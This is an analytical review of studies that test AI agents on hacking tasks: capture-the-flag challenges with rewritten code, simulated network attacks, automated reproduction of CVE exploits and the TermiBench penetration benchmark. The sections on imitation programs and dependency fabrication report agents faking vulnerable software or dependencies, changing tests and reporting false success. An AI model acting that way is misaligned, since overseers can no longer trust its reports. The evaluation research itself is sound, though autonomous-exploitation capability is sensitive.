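Deng and colleagues inferred the causes of failure from failed runs, so people can disagree about what went wrong. An experimenter can avoid much of this guesswork by changing only a task's surface details, such as the names in a program or the addresses on a network, and keeping the route to the flag the same.

One capture-the-flag challenge contains a function called `print_flag` that the program never calls. A model can solve the challenge by working out what each function does or by noticing the name. Both methods earn the same score on the original challenge, but only the first works after someone renames the function to a random string.

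The usual alternative is to test agents on new challenges, as Lee and colleagues did with live competitions, but new challenges may also be harder. Rewriting an existing challenge keeps the underlying puzzle the same. However, a model that remembers the general method from a published solution can still apply it to the rewritten version, so the test can miss this kind of memorization.

### How Evolve-CTF rewrites a program

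*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites Python challenges. The new code looks different but does the same thing, so the original attack still works. The tool checks this by running each challenge's reference solution.

Evolve-CTF produces 24 versions of a challenge, including the original. It keeps the original names or replaces them (two options), then inserts nothing, one of four kinds of useless code or text, or a mixture of all four (six options). Finally, it leaves the result readable or obfuscates it, making it deliberately hard to read (two options).

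Honarvar and colleagues wanted challenges that models could already solve, because making an unsolved challenge harder would reveal little. They tested leading 2025 models on 38 Python challenges. The models reliably solved 19 of 20 from InterCode-CTF, the high-school benchmark, but only 2 of 18 from Cybench, the professional one. After removing some with faulty files or solutions, the team kept 16 challenges, 14 of them from InterCode-CTF. The results therefore show how well agents cope with changes to easy challenges.

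The experiment covered nine models, all released in 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four of them also ran with a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. An agent could run shell commands and Python programs, process up to 200,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and submit three flags.

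| Change to the code | What the tool does | Success | Success with renaming as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments | Adds irrelevant or meaningless comments | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditionals | Adds branches that never run, or wraps code in error handling | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions | Adds functions the program doesn't need | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops | Adds loops that never run | 88.5% | 81.2% |
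| Combination | Adds some of all four | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation | Renames everything, encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Renaming alone made almost no difference, so these models didn't need helpful names on easy challenges. Most other single changes also left success above 90%. This is good evidence that the agents weren't only recognizing familiar-looking code. But renaming had more effect when the program also contained useless code. Adding renaming to the combination lowered success by about eight points, compared with less than one point for renaming alone. Names probably help a model decide which parts of a cluttered program to ignore.

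The averages somewhat overstate the agents' robustness. In three of the 16 challenges, running the supplied program is enough to get the flag, and the instructions hint at this. Models solved these almost every time, however much the tool had changed the code, because they didn't have to read it. If success on these three was 100%, the rate on the other 13 was about 56% for the combination and 12% for obfuscation.

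### Remembered flags

Rewriting the code doesn't change the flag, so a model that had memorized the flag could submit it for any version. This is a realistic concern. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges and also asked them for the flags given only the challenge descriptions. Without the programs, models reproduced flags from picoCTF, the competition that supplied InterCode-CTF's challenges, but showed very little recall of flags from NYU CTF Bench, the university-level benchmark.

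Memorized flags probably don't explain much of the success in Evolve-CTF, however. A model that knew the flag could have submitted it just as easily after obfuscation, yet the success rate on the harder challenges was then only about 12%.

Benkraouda and colleagues also ran agents on challenges with new names or reworded descriptions, and the agents still solved most of the ones they had solved originally. Evolve-CTF changes the program itself. Together, the two studies suggest that memory raised some scores but the agents could also analyse programs.

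### Why four small changes did more damage than expected

The combination had a much larger effect than any of its parts. One way to judge whether it was larger than expected is to treat each kind of inserted code as a separate hurdle, with its own chance of stopping the agent. The chance of clearing all four is then the product of the four success rates:

0.885 × 0.951 × 0.943 × 0.970 ≈ 0.77

The agents solved 64%, which is 13 points lower. Honarvar and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 59% to 69% for the combination, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

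The true gap is probably larger. Agents failed on 2% of attempts even with the original code, and the product counts those failures four times. Counting them once raises the prediction to about 82%. Evolve-CTF also limits the total amount of code it inserts, so the combination contains less of each kind than the single changes do, which should have made each kind easier to handle.

Even so, independence is only a rough baseline. The success rates are averages over many challenges and models, and the same difficult challenges may account for most of the failures under every change. If so, more runs should succeed under all four changes than the product of the rates predicts.

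The shared token limit has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent needs 50,000 tokens for the original challenge and another 45,000 to deal with each kind of useless code. With one kind it needs 95,000, well within the limit of 200,000. With all four it needs 230,000 and fails. The agent would then succeed every time with any one kind and never with all four, even if it never misunderstood anything. The real combination uses less of each kind, so the effect would be weaker, but small increases in work can still add up and push the agent over the limit.

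### More searching, but little benefit from more reasoning

Agents worked much harder on the combination, according to the logs. Over 1,040 runs, they made 4,440 tool calls on the original code, 4,535 on renamed code and 8,776 on the combination. They printed whole files about as often, but they used grep, a text-search program, 1,786 times, compared with no more than 26 times on the originals. They also used sed, which can print selected lines, 943 times, up from 124.

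In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 had to decrypt a message hidden in a cluttered program. It searched for functions that convert between text and numbers, which this kind of encryption needs, and then read only the lines around them. The model adapted its method to the new situation, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on generalization.

Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit and 1.1% ended because the agent had submitted three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly made agents work harder and did not usually cause faulty reasoning. But an agent that has misunderstood the program may also keep searching until it runs out of tokens, so reaching the limit does not show why a run failed.

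Rerunning the failures with more tokens would help settle this, but the team couldn't afford it. Benkraouda and colleagues did try larger token budgets in their own tests. The extra tokens turned only about 4 of 28 failures by Claude Opus 4.7 and 3 of 29 by GPT-5 into successes, so the researchers concluded that most of these failures came from a lack of competence. Their challenges were harder than those in Evolve-CTF, where agents could nearly always solve the original within the limit, so more tokens might have fixed a larger share of the Evolve-CTF failures.

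The high reasoning setting made little difference. Honarvar and colleagues scored each configuration by how often it beat the others on the same version of a challenge, counting a tie as half a win. With high reasoning, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 46% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 56%, while those of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max barely changed.

Benkraouda and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. Opus 4.7 solved 52% of a set of challenges at low reasoning effort and 45% at the highest setting. GPT-5 improved from 36% to 44% at its highest setting but did worse at the medium one. A plausible reason is that longer thinking doesn't reveal what is in a file the agent hasn't searched properly. Agents also solved the easier versions in Evolve-CTF so often that more reasoning had little room to help.

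### Is obfuscated code unfamiliar or just harder?

Obfuscation caused the largest drop, but it is the weakest evidence about generalization. It is meant to make code hard for people to read, so a human expert would also need longer and might also fail. Renaming a function or moving a service to another port adds little work for someone who understands the task, but if the code is compressed and encrypted, they also have to recover something readable.

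In two runs on the same obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly recognized that the code was compressed and wrote a program to unpack it. In the first run, the program worked and the model solved the challenge with relative ease. In the second, the program contained a syntax error, and the model tried several other approaches before writing a correct version. By then it had too few tokens left to finish. Since the model had recognized the compression both times, the failure had more to do with recovering from a small mistake than with unfamiliar code.

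To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, an experimenter would need to test people on both the original and the changed version. If people did nearly as well on both and agents did much worse on the second, the agents would have a problem with unfamiliar code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CREBench*, came fairly close to this test. They wrote programs that use 48 standard encryption algorithms, each at three levels of complexity:

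1. The compiler translates the source code without optimizing it, so much of the original structure remains.
2. The compiler optimizes the code heavily, which rearranges it and makes it harder to follow.
3. The program also disguises the fixed numbers that identify an algorithm and restores them only when it runs.

An agent has to identify the algorithm, extract the secret key, rewrite the encryption code and recover the flag. Every model did worse at each successive level. The best model, GPT-5.4, recovered 59% of flags across all three levels and scored 64 out of 100 on average. A team of three human experts scored 92 on the third level, so people could still solve the challenges with the numbers disguised.

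The experts also found it hard to identify the algorithm, partly because of the disguised numbers. But they attempted only the third level, so nobody knows how much better they would have done on the first. They had two hours per challenge and could look things up online, while the models had 30 rounds. The comparison shows that experts were better at the task, but not that they coped better with the change.

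The models' mistakes are stronger evidence of a generalization limit. When a program used an unfamiliar algorithm, models often named a familiar one with a similar structure. GPT-5.2 wrongly identified an algorithm as AES, the most widely used encryption standard, 181 times, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so 306 times. Chen and colleagues found that the models recognized the general design but missed the details that distinguish related algorithms. A better debugger alone would not fix this, because the model had already settled on the wrong answer.

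Tools still accounted for part of the shortfall. On the hardest combination of settings, GPT-5.4 recovered 39.6% of flags in the researchers' own harness and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex. Failed runs tended to include long, repetitive debugging sessions, while successful runs used the debugger briefly to check a specific point. Chen and colleagues treat heavy debugger use as a sign that the model is already failing, not as the cause.

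Models may also differ in how well they handle heavy obfuscation. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested models on restoring readable code after one to six layers of obfuscation. One specialized model, ReCopilot, fell from 74% to 55% on a measure of how well the restored code kept its meaning. General reasoning models held up better under many layers. This is consistent with the weak effect of reasoning in Evolve-CTF, because the study compared different models rather than different reasoning settings on the same model.

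Obfuscated programs are common in commercial software, but *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that researchers often exclude them from studies because they are difficult for language models. A benchmark built this way omits programs that agents would encounter in practice, even if difficulty and unfamiliarity both contribute to the failures it avoids.

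### A network with new addresses

Evolve-CTF changes the code an agent reads, while *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) changes the addresses of the machines the agent attacks. The paper uses NetSecGame, a simulator of a small company network with two groups of five machines. The agent starts on an ordinary office machine and has 100 steps to find a server with valuable data, take control of it and send the data to a machine on the internet.

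The team created six versions of this network with different addresses but the same machines, services and firewall rules. They trained the agents that needed training on five versions and tested agents on the sixth.

Several of the agents use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error from rewards for success and penalties for mistakes. They are much smaller than language models and have no hacking knowledge before training. Two others, MAML and Reptile, learn in a way meant to help them adapt quickly, and they could practise on the sixth network before the test. The "conceptual" agent replaces addresses with descriptions, such as "a machine that accepts remote logins".

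Two agents use a language model, gpt-oss-120b. ReAct gives the model the rules, a description of what the agent has found and its last ten actions, and asks it to choose the next action. LLM-BERT uses the same model to analyse the situation, but smaller models trained on ReAct's logs choose the action.

| Agent | Preparation for the sixth network | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 6% |
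| DQN, two versions | Training on five networks | 2% and 3% |
| DDQN | Training on five networks | 0% |
| Reptile | Training, then practice on the sixth network | 3% |
| MAML | Training, then practice on the sixth network | 40% |
| Conceptual agent | Training with descriptions in place of addresses | 66% |
| LLM-BERT | Training on logs from five networks | 52% |
| ReAct | Instructions only | 95% |

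The two DQN agents and DDQN did worse than random choice, although nothing about the attack had changed. DDQN seems to have failed because of how it turned a description of the network into numbers. When Ondřej and colleagues converted descriptions of the same network with four sets of addresses, the results formed four separate clusters. DDQN therefore treated the same situation as a new one when the addresses changed.

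The evidence that new addresses caused these failures is weaker than the table suggests. The paper gives DDQN's success rate on familiar networks as 100% in one place and zero in another. If zero is correct, DDQN had learned no successful strategy to transfer to new networks. The DQN agents did better, succeeding 25% and 35% of the time, when they trained and tested on a single network. But their inputs contained no addresses, so they can't have memorized them directly. Something else must have contributed to the drop, such as the difficulty of learning from five networks at once.

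The conceptual agent's result is better evidence that removing irrelevant details helps. The agent succeeded on the sixth network about 66% of the time, averaged over 100 repetitions, without any practice on it. However, it needed 331,000 training episodes, and part of its success may be due to rules its designers wrote to stop it from repeating actions or trying impossible ones.

ReAct never trained on the first five networks, so the sixth was no less familiar to it than the others. Its 95% therefore shows how well a prompted model plays the game, not how much its performance drops when the addresses change. LLM-BERT gives more direct evidence about transfer because its smaller models trained on logs from the five networks. It won 52.2% of episodes on one of those networks and 51.6% on the sixth.

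A language model should handle new addresses easily, because its instructions list the current addresses at every step and it only has to copy the right one into its next action. The simulator also carries out each action, much as Incalmo does, so the model never has to choose a scanner's settings or interpret the scanner's output. A high score therefore shows that the model can plan this attack with unfamiliar addresses, but not that it can carry it out with real tools.

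### Loops of invalid actions

ReAct lost only 13 of 263 episodes, 12 of them because it kept submitting invalid actions until it reached the limit on such errors. The agent has to write each action in a strict format that the simulator can read. Losses lasted 97 steps on average, compared with 28 for wins, and contained more repeated actions.

This looks more like a gap in the tooling than a failure to handle new addresses. Ondřej and colleagues suggest the agent usually had a suitable plan but got stuck carrying it out. A harness could check an action's format before submitting it, or block an action that has already failed several times. The conceptual agent already had a similar rule against repetition, and testing ReAct with the same rule would show how many of the 12 losses it could avoid. However, a model that repeats a rejected action ten times is also failing to use clear feedback.

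LLM-BERT had the same weakness to a greater degree. The episodes it lost also contained many repeated actions, and longer episodes contained more of them. Once it departed from a good sequence of actions, it seldom recovered. Its success rate was almost the same on a familiar network, so the addresses had little to do with this.

### More solves after shuffling the environment

Changing the surface details sometimes appears to improve performance. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected successful runs on 658 challenges as training data. They gave models up to four attempts at each challenge, either in a fixed environment or in one that changed before every attempt. The changes included new port numbers, file locations and flags, as well as added irrelevant code.

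In four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 169 challenges at least once with a fixed environment and 211 with a changing one. DeepSeek-V3 improved more, from 156 to 217. Zhuo and colleagues say this confirms that variety keeps agents from relying too heavily on details of one environment.

That explanation is doubtful because the models did not learn between attempts, so they could not have become too accustomed to the previous attempt's environment. A model might still have had habits from its original training, but shuffling the environment would more likely disrupt those habits than help the model.

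Broken environments are a more likely explanation for at least part of the gain. A language model wrote the set-up files, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the environment helped agents escape the model's mistakes. Suppose one environment in ten contains a fault that makes the challenge impossible, and the agent always succeeds in the others. If the environment never changes, the agent solves 90% of the challenges, however many attempts it gets. If each of four attempts uses a new environment with the same risk of a fault, the chance that all four are faulty is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The agent then solves nearly every challenge at least once, although its success rate per attempt is still 90%.

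The real environments were probably not this faulty. In the team's automatic checks, 98% of challenges started and responded correctly each time. But those checks did not show that every challenge was solvable, and Qwen3-Coder's gain was only 6% of the challenges. Shuffling may also have made some versions easier by chance, which would give an agent more opportunities for one lucky success.

Counting challenges solved at least once is reasonable for the team's purpose, because one successful run is enough to provide a training example, but it is a poor measure of reliability. An agent that solves 200 challenges once each in four attempts scores twice as high as one that solves 100 challenges on all four attempts, despite succeeding half as often. This matters here because many challenges in the team's data had only one success in 12 attempts.

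A better test of robustness would compare success per attempt in the fixed and shuffled environments, using only environments where a reference solution works. Evolve-CTF did both for code. With the same checks, CTF-Dojo could show whether moving a file or changing a port makes an agent fail. Those changes are closer to what happens on a real network than adding loops that never run.

### The tools stayed the same

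None of these experiments isolated the effect of changing the tools. Agents in Evolve-CTF could search cluttered code because grep and sed worked as usual. NetSecGame has no security tools to run. CTF-Dojo's shuffling could alter the installed software, but the results don't separate the effect of that change from the effects of new ports, files and flags.

An agent could therefore pass every test here and still fail because of problems seen in Cochise, such as a renamed program or an option that changed after the model's training. A direct test would keep the same target but replace one familiar tool with a version that has different option names or a new output format. Half of the runs could include a manual. If the manual restored the original success rate, the agent would have lacked only documentation. If the agent still failed after reading it, the problem would be applying a known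 skill through an unfamiliar tool.

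## CVE-Genie: getting the right version of vulnerable software to run

A flaw exists only in certain releases of a program. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f and was fixed in 1.0.1g. Studying Heartbleed requires one of those old releases, its dependencies (the other software it needs to run), and compatible build tools and settings. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, point out that assembling these gets harder over time, even for flaws that someone has reproduced before.

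Reproducing a flaw means running the vulnerable version and showing that an attack on it works. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws, or about ten hours each. A major obstacle was that vulnerability reports left out details of dependencies and build settings.

CVE-Genie uses language models to do this work automatically. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of them (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. A revised paper, *CVE-Genie* (2026), analyses the failures in more detail.

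### Four stages

CVE-Genie starts with a CVE number and works through four stages:

1. **Gather information.** Ordinary software downloads the source code of the latest affected release, any security advisories (public notices about the flaw) and the patch that fixed it. A language model condenses the advisories and patch into a summary.
2. **Rebuild the environment.** One agent reads the project's files and plans the installation. A second agent installs and starts the software, and a third reviews the log for mistakes.
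3. **Reproduce the flaw.** An agent writes an exploit and runs it, and another agent reviews the attempt.
4. **Verify.** An agent writes a test that prints a flag only if the exploit has the effect described in the CVE. The system runs the test, and a reviewer checks its logic.

The second stage can be very easy. One flaw affected every version of the Python library sqlparse before 0.5.0. The agent installed version 0.4.4 from Python's public package collection with one command. The whole reproduction took five minutes and cost 27 cents.

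Lunary, a web application, was harder to get running because it needed a database and its installation instructions gave the wrong locations for important settings files. The models consistently missed errors like these until Ullah and colleagues added the planning agent.

### More failures in setup than in exploitation

The clearest count of failures by stage comes from a trial on 60 CVEs, which the team used to choose a model for each job. The researchers checked the results by hand:

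| Stage | CVEs that reached it | CVEs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the environment | 60 | 32 |
| Reproduce the flaw | 32 | 16 |
| Verify | 16 | 15 |

Setup therefore accounted for 28 of the 45 failures. But this probably overstates how hard setup is compared with exploitation, because a weaker model did the setup. A small model, o4-mini, installed the software, since a stronger one would have cost $10 to $20 per CVE, while o3 wrote the exploits.

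Some of the setup failures were also due to chance. In one run, the agent broke the installation by changing the setting for where the shell looks for programs. A second attempt on a fresh machine succeeded. When the team reran the failed CVEs, up to seven times in all, the number of successes rose to 38 of 60.

In the full test, all three runs hit the limit of $5 or 45 minutes for 198 of the 413 failed CVEs. About 80% of these cases hit the cost limit, more often while the agent was writing the exploit (59%) than during setup (41%). Runs hit the time limit mostly on compiled programs, where one build attempt could take 10 to 15 minutes. Another seven CVEs needed Windows, macOS or Microsoft's web-server software, which CVE-Genie's Linux machine could not provide.

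The 51% success rate is probably an underestimate. Ullah and colleagues checked 50 reported failures by hand and found 12 in which a reviewing agent had rejected a correct exploit for lack of proof. If that sample is typical, about 100 of the 413 failures were successes, and the true rate was about 63%. They also checked 50 reported successes, and all were genuine.

### Imitations of the vulnerable program

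The reviewing agents were strict because the setup agents repeatedly made three kinds of mistake. They installed the newest version of a package, which no longer had the flaw. They assumed without checking that a server had started. When they could not install the real program, they wrote a simplified imitation of it.

An imitation can make a failed run look like a success, because the agent can write the flaw into its own program and then exploit it. The setup agent usually corrected minor omissions after one round of feedback, but it was still producing imitations after five rounds.

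Newer models do this too. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and the five included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In 45% of the 450 runs, the agent attacked an imitation instead of the real firmware. In another 21%, it got stuck trying to start the firmware on an ordinary computer, and in 17% it failed to obtain the right firmware. The models succeeded on the real firmware in only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw.

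Firmware is an extreme case because it often depends on a particular device's hardware. For one flaw in Xiaomi devices, however, the obstacle was an untested assumption rather than hardware. The plans were written as if the firmware was unavailable, and in 14 of 15 runs the agent accepted this and wrote an imitation. In the other run, the agent had the same tools but checked Xiaomi's download server and found the firmware.

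GLM-5.2 achieved five of the eight successes. He, Wu and colleagues attribute its lead to better fallback plans and persistence in looking for firmware. They also found that stronger models did not necessarily produce fewer imitations.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested a similar situation in ordinary programming. The researchers gave agents projects that needed an unavailable dependency, so the correct response was to report that setup was impossible. Agents could pass a project's tests only by writing a replacement for the dependency or changing the tests. One harness, SetupX, sometimes reported success after its agent had done this. For a security test, such a replacement may be worse than an error message, because the program appears to work but may no longer contain the flaw.

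### Newer systems

*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAILOR, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most of its work. TAILOR handles web applications and other programs differently, and it checks that the right version is running before it attempts an exploit. It reproduced 112 of 200 CVEs (56%) at an average cost of $2.79. Setup remained the main obstacle with this newer model, accounting for 52 of the 88 failures, compared with 16 during exploitation and 20 during verification.

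The 200 CVEs included 79 that CVE-Genie had failed to reproduce, and TAILOR reproduced 34 of them. This shows that many of the earlier failures were avoidable, but not whether the improvement came from the better model or the better harness.

In another test, the team kept the model the same and ran ten web flaws that TAILOR had already reproduced through TAILOR's process for non-web programs, which is based on CVE-Genie's. Only two succeeded, and the other eight failed before the agent attempted an exploit. This points to a tooling gap, though the team chose only CVEs that had already succeeded, so a few might have failed on a second run anyway.

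TAILOR reproduced 45% of the flaws published in 2024 or earlier, compared with 64% of those from 2025 and 61% of those from 2026. This is consistent with old software being harder to rebuild. However, the older group probably contains many of the CVEs on which CVE-Genie had already failed, which would lower TAILOR's success rate on that group regardless of age.

NICE deals with ageing software by having an agent write a recipe that fixes the exact version of everything on the machine, drawing on a package collection whose history goes back to 2003. Other people can rebuild the same environment from the recipe years later. Nguyen and colleagues report that their automated version reproduced 54.5% of 110 CVEs, at 73 cents each. Another system, *CVE-Factory* (2026), achieved 66.2% on recent flaws. These systems worked on different sets of CVEs, so the percentages don't show which is best.

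### What ready-made containers leave out

In most benchmarks, the agent doesn't have to do this work because the developers have already found the right version, made it run and shipped it in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. According to Ullah and colleagues, preparing and checking sets of only 15 to 40 CVEs sometimes took earlier studies 720 hours or more. *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests attacks on the JavaScript engine V8, comes with five working builds of each vulnerable version and four of the fixed one. It also keeps every dependency at its original version, because changes in dependencies had caused problems in two earlier benchmarks.

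This preparation is sensible if the aim is to measure exploitation alone, but it can make an agent look more capable than it would be if it had to set up the software itself. In CVE-Genie's 60-CVE trial, the agents exploited 16 of the 32 programs they had managed to set up, which is 50% of those programs but 27% of all 60 CVEs. Testing only on the 32 working environments would give a success rate of 50%, with no sign that 28 targets were missing.

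Benchmark builders also drop software they can't get to run. CVE-Factory, which turns CVEs into benchmark tasks, abandons a CVE if its environment still fails after three repair attempts. The environments it completes score 96% when compared with experts' versions.

But the missing targets are unlikely to be a random sample. CVE-Genie did much better on web languages such as JavaScript and PHP than on compiled ones such as C and Go. It reproduced 79% of flaws in which certain text makes a program's pattern matching extremely slow, but only 30% of flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released. A benchmark built from its successes would have too many of the first kind and too few of the second. Even ReproBench, which makes agents do the setup, includes only flaws whose firmware its builders could still obtain.

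The hidden preparation matters more for some uses of the score than for others. A company that wants to know whether a flaw affects its product may have to rebuild an old version, so a score that leaves out setup would overstate the agent's usefulness. An attacker who targets a live server doesn't have to install the software, because the owner has already done so. The attacker may still need to work out which version is running or build a private copy to develop an exploit on, and packaged exploits can have their own dependency problems. Even so, leaving out setup probably exaggerates an agent's usefulness for research more than its danger to a running server.

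### Missing software or poor diagnosis?

Dependency problems often look like a lack of tools. Even an excellent engineer may be unable to install an old library that has disappeared from the internet, and an archive of old packages would solve that problem. Documentation also helps. When Ullah and colleagues removed the security advisories for 15 CVEs that CVE-Genie normally reproduced, it reproduced only 11. Most of the new failures were in setup and verification, not in writing the exploit. In the full test, many web applications relied on online installation guides that the agents couldn't open from their offline machine.

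But better documentation can't cover every mismatch, because often nobody has written down which versions work together. The agent may see only an error in one library when the cause is the age of another. It then has to guess the cause, test the guess and drop it if it is wrong. The Xiaomi runs show that agents easily skip the testing step.

Results also varied widely between models in the same harness. In the 60-CVE trial, o4-mini set up 32 projects, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up on most projects. Qwen 3 often described the installation steps without running them, a problem that a larger archive of packages would not have fixed.

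Newer models can reproduce some firmware flaws without a design like CVE-Genie's, which Ullah and colleagues concluded in 2025 was necessary. They had given all the work to a single o3 agent, and it reproduced none of the 15 CVEs that the full system could handle. In ReproBench, four of the five newer models reproduced at least one firmware flaw in a general coding harness, with no separate agents for planning, installing and reviewing.

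## TermiBench: targets without hints and with irrelevant services

Benchmark builders have to decide how much to tell the agent about the vulnerable program. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, built 33 capture-the-flag challenges, some with detailed instructions. The instructions for one give an administrator's username and password, the location of the flag and the name of the toolkit to attack with. They even include a reminder to type "exit" before running commands outside the toolkit, which prevents a common problem with interactive programs.

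The paper introducing TermiBench, a benchmark released in September 2025, argues that tests like this overstate what agents can do. It objects to the hints, to machines that run only one vulnerable service, and to the use of a flag as the goal, since a real attacker usually wants control of the machine. Gioacchini and colleagues had similarly complained a year earlier that Cybench's challenges often contain clues and typically involve a single service on a prepared machine.

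TermiBench removes the hints, adds irrelevant services and requires agents to take control of the machine. Two older agents took over few or none of its servers, while the creators' own agent, TermiAgent, took over about half. Removing hints lowered scores sharply, but adding irrelevant services had little effect, so the results support some of the creators' objections more than others.

### 510 servers with one way in

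Each of TermiBench's 510 servers has one vulnerable service. The flaws are 30 CVEs published between 2015 and 2025, which affect 25 services and let an attacker run commands over the network. Thirty of the servers run only the vulnerable service. The other 480 also run one, three, five or seven harmless services, with 120 servers for each number. These services are drawn from 14 common programs, such as databases and mail servers.

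The agent receives only an address or a range of addresses and succeeds if it obtains a shell on the server. The benchmark's stated goal is full control, but its main score counts any shell, including an ordinary user's. Only 46% of TermiAgent's successes gave it root access, which is full control of a Linux machine.

The creators tested agents on 230 of the servers: all 30 without harmless services, and 50 chosen at random from each of the other groups. Each agent had five attempts per server, and one success was enough. They also ran the agents on AutoPenBench, along with a simple agent that comes with that benchmark:

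| Agent | Test | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent | Challenges, out of 33 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| TermiAgent | Servers, out of 230 | 91 | 128 | 118 | 131 |
| VulnBot | Challenges, out of 33 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBot | Servers, out of 230 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| PentestGPT | Challenges, out of 33 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PentestGPT | Servers, out of 230 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
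| AutoPenBench's own agent | Challenges, out of 33 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

PentestGPT's scores of zero are weak evidence about its hacking ability. It was designed to advise a person, but the TermiBench evaluation used a version that copies its commands into a shell automatically. In more than half of the attempts, PentestGPT wrote a scan command with a placeholder instead of the server's address, which a person would have filled in. The later PentestGPT framework runs by itself, and in tests by Lovelace and colleagues it succeeded on three practice machines without an attack plan in its instructions.

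VulnBot did worse with GPT-5 than with DeepSeek-V3 because of its harness. GPT-5 wrote commands that were about 41% longer and often chained several programs together, which VulnBot's software could not handle. The harness's limitations became a bigger problem as the model improved, so a new model's low score in an old harness may be weak evidence of the model's ability.

### How much the hints were worth

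To measure the effect of hints, the creators rewrote AutoPenBench's instructions to include only the network's address range and the goal of finding the flag. They then reran two of the agents:

| Agent and model | Solved with hints | Solved without hints | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 8 | 47% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 | 10 | 33% |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 3 | 67% |
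| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 | 2 | 71% |

The comparison with and without hints is the best controlled in the study, because the challenges, agents and models stayed the same. It supports the claim that hints inflate scores, at least for these agents. But the hints gave several kinds of help. A pointer to the right service saves the agent a search, while a password may be necessary and impossible to find by reasonable means. The reminder to type "exit" makes up for a weakness in handling interactive programs. The experiment removed all of these together, so it can't show which kind mattered most.

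Help from a person during the attack can make an even bigger difference. Gioacchini and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent that worked alone and another that received one sub-task at a time from a person, who could change the plan after reading its reports. The agent working alone solved 21% of the challenges, and the assisted agent solved 64%. On the 11 challenges based on real CVEs, they solved one and eight respectively. The agent working alone always found the target machine, but it identified the vulnerable application in only about half of these 11 cases, partly because it relied on the scanner's description instead of looking at the service itself.

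In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents' ability to find a flaw separately from their ability to exploit it. They ran five agents, all using the much newer Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 web flaws. Each agent first had to identify the flaw by its CVE number. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer before it tried to exploit the flaw.

The agents named 48% to 58% of the flaws without help. Once they knew which flaw they were dealing with, they exploited 48% to 66%. When Yu and colleagues gave them a knowledge base that included tested example attacks, the agents named 84% to 90% of the flaws and exploited 62% to 90%.

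The paper contrasts an exploitation rate of up to 90% with an identification rate of about 50%, but agents had the knowledge base only for the first. Under equal conditions, the two rates were much closer. An agent might exploit a flaw without knowing its CVE number, so the identification rate probably understates how often agents could have gone on to attack. If the knowledge base mainly covers flaws in the test, it also acts as a hint by narrowing the possibilities.

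### Harmless services made little difference

The table below shows how often each agent took over a TermiBench server, combining the results for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B. It omits Qwen3-8B because the published breakdown for TermiAgent with that model adds up to 111 servers, not the reported 131.

| Harmless services on the server | VulnBot | TermiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 42% |
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
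| 3 | 3% | 48% |
| 5 | 2% | 48% |
| 7 | 2% | 55% |

VulnBot's success rate fell by about half when servers also ran harmless services, which the creators attribute to its inability to rule them out. But these percentages are based on only 23 successes in total. VulnBot also failed on 96% of the servers without harmless services, so those services can't be the main reason it did badly.

TermiAgent's rate rose slightly. More services should not make an attack easier, so the likely cause is sampling. The 50 servers in each of the larger groups were chosen at random, and some groups may have contained more of the easy flaws. The same variation could hide a small harmful effect of the extra services.

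VulnBot's results suggest that most of the drop from ordinary challenges to TermiBench comes from removing the hints. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 27% of AutoPenBench with hints and 9% without them. It took over 6.5% of the servers in TermiBench, which also changes the challenges, the goal and the number of services. Because the 9% and 6.5% come from different tasks, their closeness may be partly a coincidence.

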